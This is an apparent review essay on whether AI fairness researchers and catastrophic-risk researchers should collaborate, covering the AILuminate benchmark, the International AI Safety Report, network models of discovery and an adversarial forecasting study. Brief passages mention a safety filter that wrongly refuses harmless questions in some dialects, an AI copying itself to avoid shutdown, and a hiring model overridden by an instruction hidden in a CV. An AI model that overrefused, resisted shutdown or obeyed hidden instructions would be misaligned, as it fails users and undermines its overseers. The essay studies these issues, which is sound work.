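This is mostly side-by-side work, since the hate prompts and the weapons prompts would each be just as useful without the other. The scoring also separates overlapping harms. The designers assume that an unsafe answer belongs to the same category as the prompt that produced it, though they acknowledge that an answer endorsing violence against a race could count as both hate and violent crime.

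The benchmark also tests for openly demeaning answers but not for broader social bias, one of the main subjects of fairness research. MLCommons explains that it covers only single exchanges, and that hazards such as bias need a longer context or repeated interactions. This is only partly convincing, because Karvonen and Marks found differences in hiring decisions by changing the name on a CV, without any long conversation. Such a test does need to compare groups, though, and AILuminate marks each answer separately. Its designers acknowledge in their list of possible failures that unconnected prompts cannot detect harms that appear only in the overall distribution of answers.

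A separate group began studying bias using pairs of prompts that differed only in gender. They planned to compare how positive or negative the responses were, as a rough proxy for stereotyping. The study started with two genders and with stereotypes from English-speaking American settings.

Other specialists also contributed through side studies. Tattle, an Indian organisation, worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts for each of two hazards, hate and sex-related crimes. The main suppliers had relied partly on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. Others therefore wrote the core of the first version, and the people with the most relevant local knowledge worked on improving future ones.

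MLCommons has since expanded the project. Its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 109 tested models and describes work on safety, jailbreaks, agents and images, but mentions no separate work on bias. The bias study may still be continuing. Jailbreaking and bias were both subjects of side studies for the first version, but only jailbreaking has its own benchmark on that page.

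The project also produced a list of problems and fixes that is useful to any benchmark designer. The list became the starting point for BenchRisk, a method for judging how much people can rely on a benchmark. More than 100 people with different concerns are quite likely to notice different ways a test can go wrong, even if they don't combine their measurements.

### A shared conference and an international report

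The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to bring the communities together more directly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite its launch as a sign that work to bridge them has already begun. Roytburg and Miller presented their study of separate co-author networks at its second conference, in 2026, and described its community as explicitly positioned between safety, ethics and alignment. Bo and colleagues found many of their survey respondents through it.

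The association has given researchers a place to study the divide and to meet people from the other side. Meeting is useful because the studies of pairs of collaborators suggest that people who already know each other find joint work easier. But the two groups can attend the same conference and go to separate sessions. Joint papers by people who met there would be better evidence of integration, and nobody appears to have counted those.

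The International AI Safety Report has a more formal structure. According to its Office of the Chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the 2026 edition, and more than 100 independent experts wrote it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel. The report reviews existing evidence on risks and ways to reduce them, rather than presenting new research.

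A mixed group can write a review without integrating its subjects. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, covered bias and loss of control in separate sections of a chapter on malfunctions. That arrangement usefully lets a government official find both subjects in one place, but it is less suited to showing how they interact, for example whether a safeguard against misuse works less well for speakers of some languages.

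### When a sponsor changes course

The British government commissioned the international report, and its AI Security Institute hosts the small staff that supports the authors. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a new remit that leaves out bias.

The change happened because a sponsor wanted something else, not because of any finding that bias research was poor or that the two subjects didn't belong together. A fairness researcher who had hoped to test models with the institute could have followed all the advice in the literature on teams and still lost a partner, because good coordination protects a project from misunderstandings among its members but not from its funders' decisions.

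Some useful contact continued under the new remit. The institute's researchers still publish on how to measure AI behaviour, and *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Avijit Ghosh, 2026) describes work with a coalition of evaluation researchers. Better records of test results also help people who study bias. Shared methods may last through a change of priorities more easily than a shared list of harms, because a sponsor can keep using a method after it loses interest in one of the harms.

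Other projects also depended on a sponsor. Anthropic supplied the models for the public constitution, chose small ones partly to stay within its computing budget, and later decided which principle to adopt. Companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their systems included in the first results. There is no evidence that these sponsors excluded subjects they didn't want covered. But in both cases the organisation with the money or the infrastructure had more control over the final product than the partner that knew most about the affected people.

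### What the surviving projects have in common

Most of these projects had a small core team, even when the author list was long. Four people led the work on the public constitution, and three set the direction of the paper on agents. AILuminate was too large for that and divided its volunteers into workstreams. This fits the evidence that coordination gets harder as mixed teams grow.

The joint projects also made something specific, such as a list of principles or a classification of access, and did not try to settle what AI research is for. Projects avoided disagreement more when their results had to be used in practice. The public constitution left out principles that divided its participants, and AILuminate postponed testing for bias. Chan and colleagues could answer an objection directly because they were writing an argument, and nobody had to turn their answer into a grade or a training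 rule.

A few people took part in more than one of these projects. Chan and Krueger worked on both FAccT papers, and Deep Ganguli, who helped lead the constitution project, also contributed to the proposal for an evaluation science. They may be unusually good at working across fields, or they may just be the people others already know to invite.

Like the radar laboratory and the museum, these projects all survived, so their common features could be misleading. A team that split up over the definition of harm probably published nothing. Suppose 50 joint projects start, 40 of them with a small core, and one in five finishes whether or not its core is small. Ten projects will finish, and eight of those will have a small core. Someone who looked only at the finished projects might conclude that a small core helped them finish, when it made no difference.

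## Should the two communities integrate at all?

A joint project takes time and money that each field could spend on its own work, so even a completed project may not be worth doing. Some researchers also think the other side's work does harm and would not want such a project to succeed. Published arguments about integration fall roughly into four positions, from full merger to open opposition.

### Merge the fields

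Roytburg and Miller want a single discipline. They argue that companies earn more from capable systems than from cautious ones, so the people who want caution should work together. In their view, a safe system must also be just, and a just system must be robust and controllable. For example, a hiring system that treats applicants fairly is not much use if one applicant can override its rules by hiding an instruction in a CV.

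They also blame the split for incomplete policy advice. They point out that UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics covers fairness but does not engage with catastrophic risks. Their claim that international safety reports largely neglect bias is too strong, since the report they cite has a section on it.

Roytburg and Miller propose conference tracks and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also want researchers to use interpretability tools in fairness audits, and participatory methods to decide which human values an overseer should enforce. Requiring co-authorship would certainly produce more joint papers, but some pairs would probably write together only to be accepted. Roytburg and Miller infer that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual, though co-authorship counts can't show why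 the two communities don't collaborate more.

### Join on selected problems

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between joining the fields' problems, communities and worldviews, and they argue only for joining the problems. They doubt that the communities could merge, because their priorities and funders differ, and they think forcing them together might weaken research that benefits from independence. But if the fields never work together, each reinvents the other's ideas and nobody studies the problems that lie between them.

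One such problem is whether companies should release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Catastrophic-risk researchers worry that a company can't recall a dangerous model after release. Fairness researchers worry that closed models let a few companies decide who can use AI and at what price. These concerns can support opposite policies, so a government that relies on a study of only one could miss important reasons to choose the other policy.

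Another shared problem is what happens when many AI systems interact. If ten banks use the same model, all ten may wrongly reject the same applicant, and a single security flaw could affect every bank at once. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers across the two fields that engaged with such collective failures.

They accept that some disagreements reflect legitimate differences in values and should remain. They also set aside goals that may be mutually exclusive, which makes their position easier to defend but leaves the hardest cases unresolved. Somebody also has to choose which shared problems to work on, and the side with more money will probably have more say.

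### Divide the labour and stay on good terms

One view is that fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers can specialise separately, just as heart surgeons and dentists do, even though both protect people's health. They would avoid the extra work of coordinating joint research and could read each other's results when they need them. The advice from Bristow and colleagues fits this view, since individuals can follow their suggestions for avoiding an us-versus-them conflict without writing papers together.

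Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer bridging the two communities but also see advantages in keeping some distance between them. In their view, distance lets researchers avoid divisive arguments, protect their funding from political polarisation and concentrate on concrete goals. The two fields can also present a united front to regulators without settling their ideological differences.

The arrangement works less well when one field's solution causes the other's problem. A team that builds a filter against weapons requests may never learn that the filter also refuses harmless questions in some dialects. The two fields also can't settle whether a company should release an open-weight model just by being polite to each other.

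### Keep apart or oppose

The strongest opposition from the fairness side comes from Gebru and Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes their paper as an attempt to explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a dominant goal. AGI usually means a system that can do most of the mental work people can.

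Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind the goal of building AGI descend from the Anglo-American eugenics movement, and that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among those pursuing it. They say the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because safety protocols can be developed for those. If they are right, a fairness researcher who helps make AGI safer lends credibility to a project that should not exist.

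The history is the weaker part of this argument, since an idea's origin is weak evidence of whether it is true or why a particular person holds it today. The point about defined tasks doesn't depend on the history. A hospital can test an X-ray-reading program against its stated purpose, but a complete test is much harder to define for a system meant to do anything. Some catastrophic-risk researchers also want companies to stop building more powerful systems, so opposition to AGI isn't limited to one of the two communities.

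Catastrophic-risk researchers may also want to stay apart because they fear losing focus. Suppose a year of the field's work lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, that would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If the benefit is proportional to effort, spending a tenth of that effort on something else would mean 80,000 fewer lives saved. Nobody can measure the 0.01 figure, so the calculation illustrates the argument but doesn't estimate the actual loss. Still, researchers who reason this way will want strong evidence that a joint project also reduces catastrophic risk.

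A broader definition of safety could also help a company look safe, because the company could report progress on the harms that are easier to reduce and say little about loss of control.

### Could joint work give companies cover?

Both communities worry about co-optation, in which an organisation takes on a critic's language or staff without changing what it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that, when cooperation is shallow, people may invoke the other community's concerns as "rhetorical cover" while keeping their own methods and priorities.

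The objection from Gebru and Torres also applies to deep and sincere cooperation. For example, a joint team might find that a company's hiring model rejects too many disabled applicants. The company might then fix the fault, advertise the audit and sell the model to twice as many employers. Disabled applicants to those employers would be better off than with the faulty model, but a researcher who thinks no such model should make hiring decisions could still reasonably say that the audit helped to spread it.

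Published results from joint projects do not show how common this is. Anthropic adopted a principle from the public constitution, a real but small change. Researchers could test this better by recording what each partner wanted at the start of a project and checking two years later which products or decisions had changed. They could then compare these companies with similar ones whose critics had stayed outside and campaigned. If the outside critics got more changes, the case for keeping the two communities apart would be much stronger.

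### Is attention zero-sum?

In 2023, a Nature editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the Washington Post made a similar argument a week later. The editorial and the Post article both implied that attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

The best test of this idea for public opinion is a set of three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online in the United States and Britain and divided them into four groups. One group read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants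 then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was less clear:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
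|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted the *P* values upwards, because at the usual threshold of 0.05 about three or four of 69 tests would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

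Six of the seven changes go against the distraction argument, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title and fits the mixed results better.

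Some catastrophic-risk advocates go further. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. But the participants read a few headlines once, whereas real coverage goes on for years. They also rated each harm separately, so they could report more worry about every harm at once.

A foundation with $10 million to give this year can't spend the same dollar on both an audit of hiring software and a test for AI deception. Similarly, a doctoral student usually has time for one thesis, and a minister may have time for one AI bill. Over a longer period, total funding can grow. If publicity about extinction persuaded the foundation to raise its AI budget from $10 million to $15 million, and a fifth still went to fairness research, fairness researchers would get $3 million instead of $2 million. They would get less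 if the budget stayed the same and their share fell.

Researchers could use grant records to see which of these happens more often. They would need to compare later fairness spending by funders that began to support catastrophic-risk work with spending by similar funders that did not. They could also ask new doctoral students in each field what they would otherwise have studied. Until someone does this, the distraction argument is untested in the form that matters most to researchers.

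Publicity about present harms might even help the catastrophic-risk side. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in message tests that public concern about AI rises when messages describe harms close to people's lives. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement. But their examples are lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, so the result doesn't show that messages about discrimination would work as well.

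### Does separation help discovery?

Researchers who share everything can all make the same mistake. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, but it used a stain that shows ulcer-causing bacteria poorly. After the study, most scientists gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and doctors came to accept it only decades later.

The philosopher Zollman (2007) used a computer model to study when this kind of error spreads. In a simple version, doctors choose between an old drug that cures 50% of patients and a new one that cures either 60% or 40%. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, sees some colleagues' results, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Each cure with the new drug multiplies the odds that it is better by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5.

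Suppose the new drug is better, and six doctors, A to F, each start 60% confident of this. Each gives it to ten patients, and they have an unlucky round. The table compares a group in which everyone sees all the results with a ring in which each doctor sees only their own results and those of two neighbours (A's neighbours are B and F).

| Doctor | Patients cured | Confidence if all results are shared | Confidence in the ring |
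|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 23% | 12% |
| B | 5 | 23% | 12% |
| C | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| D | 6 | 23% | 77% |
| E | 5 | 23% | 77% |
| F | 5 | 23% | 12% |

When they share everything, all six doctors go back to the old drug. Nobody tests the new one again, so they never discover their mistake. In the ring, C, D and E haven't heard about A's bad results and keep using the new drug. If C cures six patients out of ten in each of the next three rounds, B's confidence climbs back to 60% and B starts using the new drug again. The ring is slower but more likely to get the right answer.

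This seems to support keeping research communities apart, but the benefit depends heavily on the model's settings. Zollman's simulations used two options with success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are extremely hard to tell apart. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with many other values. With six researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and had effectively disappeared by 53%.

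The ring's advantage also shrank in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group took 20. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that isolation helps only when there are few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Even then, they recommend collecting more data or deliberately testing the option that looks worse, rather than cutting communication.

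In other models, partial contact between groups works better than either isolation or full contact. In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023), people do better when they form tightly connected groups with weak links between them. Members of a group tend to copy one another, but different groups try different things, and successes still spread between groups eventually. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review, cites a related finding that partly connected groups are better at producing inventions that combine separately developed ideas. Both results lend some support to researchers who would rather share a few problems and an occasional workshop than merge.

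All these models assume that everyone is trying to answer the same question and would recognise a good answer. Fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers mostly ask different questions, so a fairness study of loan decisions does not keep risk researchers from settling on a mistaken theory of AI deception. Separation could help in the way Zollman describes only where the fields overlap, for example when both test the same chatbot.

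A funder could run that comparison by asking forty small teams to look for faults in one chatbot, with half of them sharing results every week and half only at the end. It could then count how many different faults each half found and how long it took. If the teams that shared weekly found fewer kinds of fault, that would be some reason to keep the fields' testing independent.

### Can structured exchange narrow disagreement?

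Weak links are only useful if people learn something from them. *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (Zollman, 2012) found that more contact between people who disagree can help them reach agreement and the truth, but does not always. The most thorough attempt to test this on AI risk had discouraging results.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The team recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. For eight weeks in 2023, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

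| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The discussions may not have caused even this small movement. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The study had no comparison group of people who made forecasts without talking to the other side. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) gives a later account in the journal Risk Analysis.

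Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Much of the remaining disagreement came from general views about the world. The sceptics expected change to be slow, and the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others.

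The most encouraging finding for joint work may be that many of the sceptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high. One thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% risk as for a 25% risk. People who think like this could support the same safety test without agreeing on the probability.

But the sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) and two subject experts, and they weren't there as fairness researchers. The groups disagreed mainly about what would happen, while fairness and catastrophic-risk researchers also disagree about whose harm comes first and who should decide, which no event in 2030 will settle. The study was also short and had participants make forecasts, so it can't show what effect two years of building a test together would have.

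An exchange that did include a prominent fairness researcher, Arvind Narayanan, produced a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Some of the writers expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while others expect much more gradual effects. They still agreed that alignment remains unsolved, that developers should be more open and submit to independent audits, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. Because they had chosen to write together, they were probably easier to reconcile than most opponents.

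A study of the two communities would need to recruit people who had not volunteered to cooperate. Researchers could pair each fairness researcher with a catastrophic-risk researcher, then randomly assign half the pairs to structured discussion and the other half only to read each other's papers. Afterwards, each person could divide an imaginary research budget and describe their partner's position, and the partner could grade the description. A year later, the researchers could check which pairs had applied for a real grant together.
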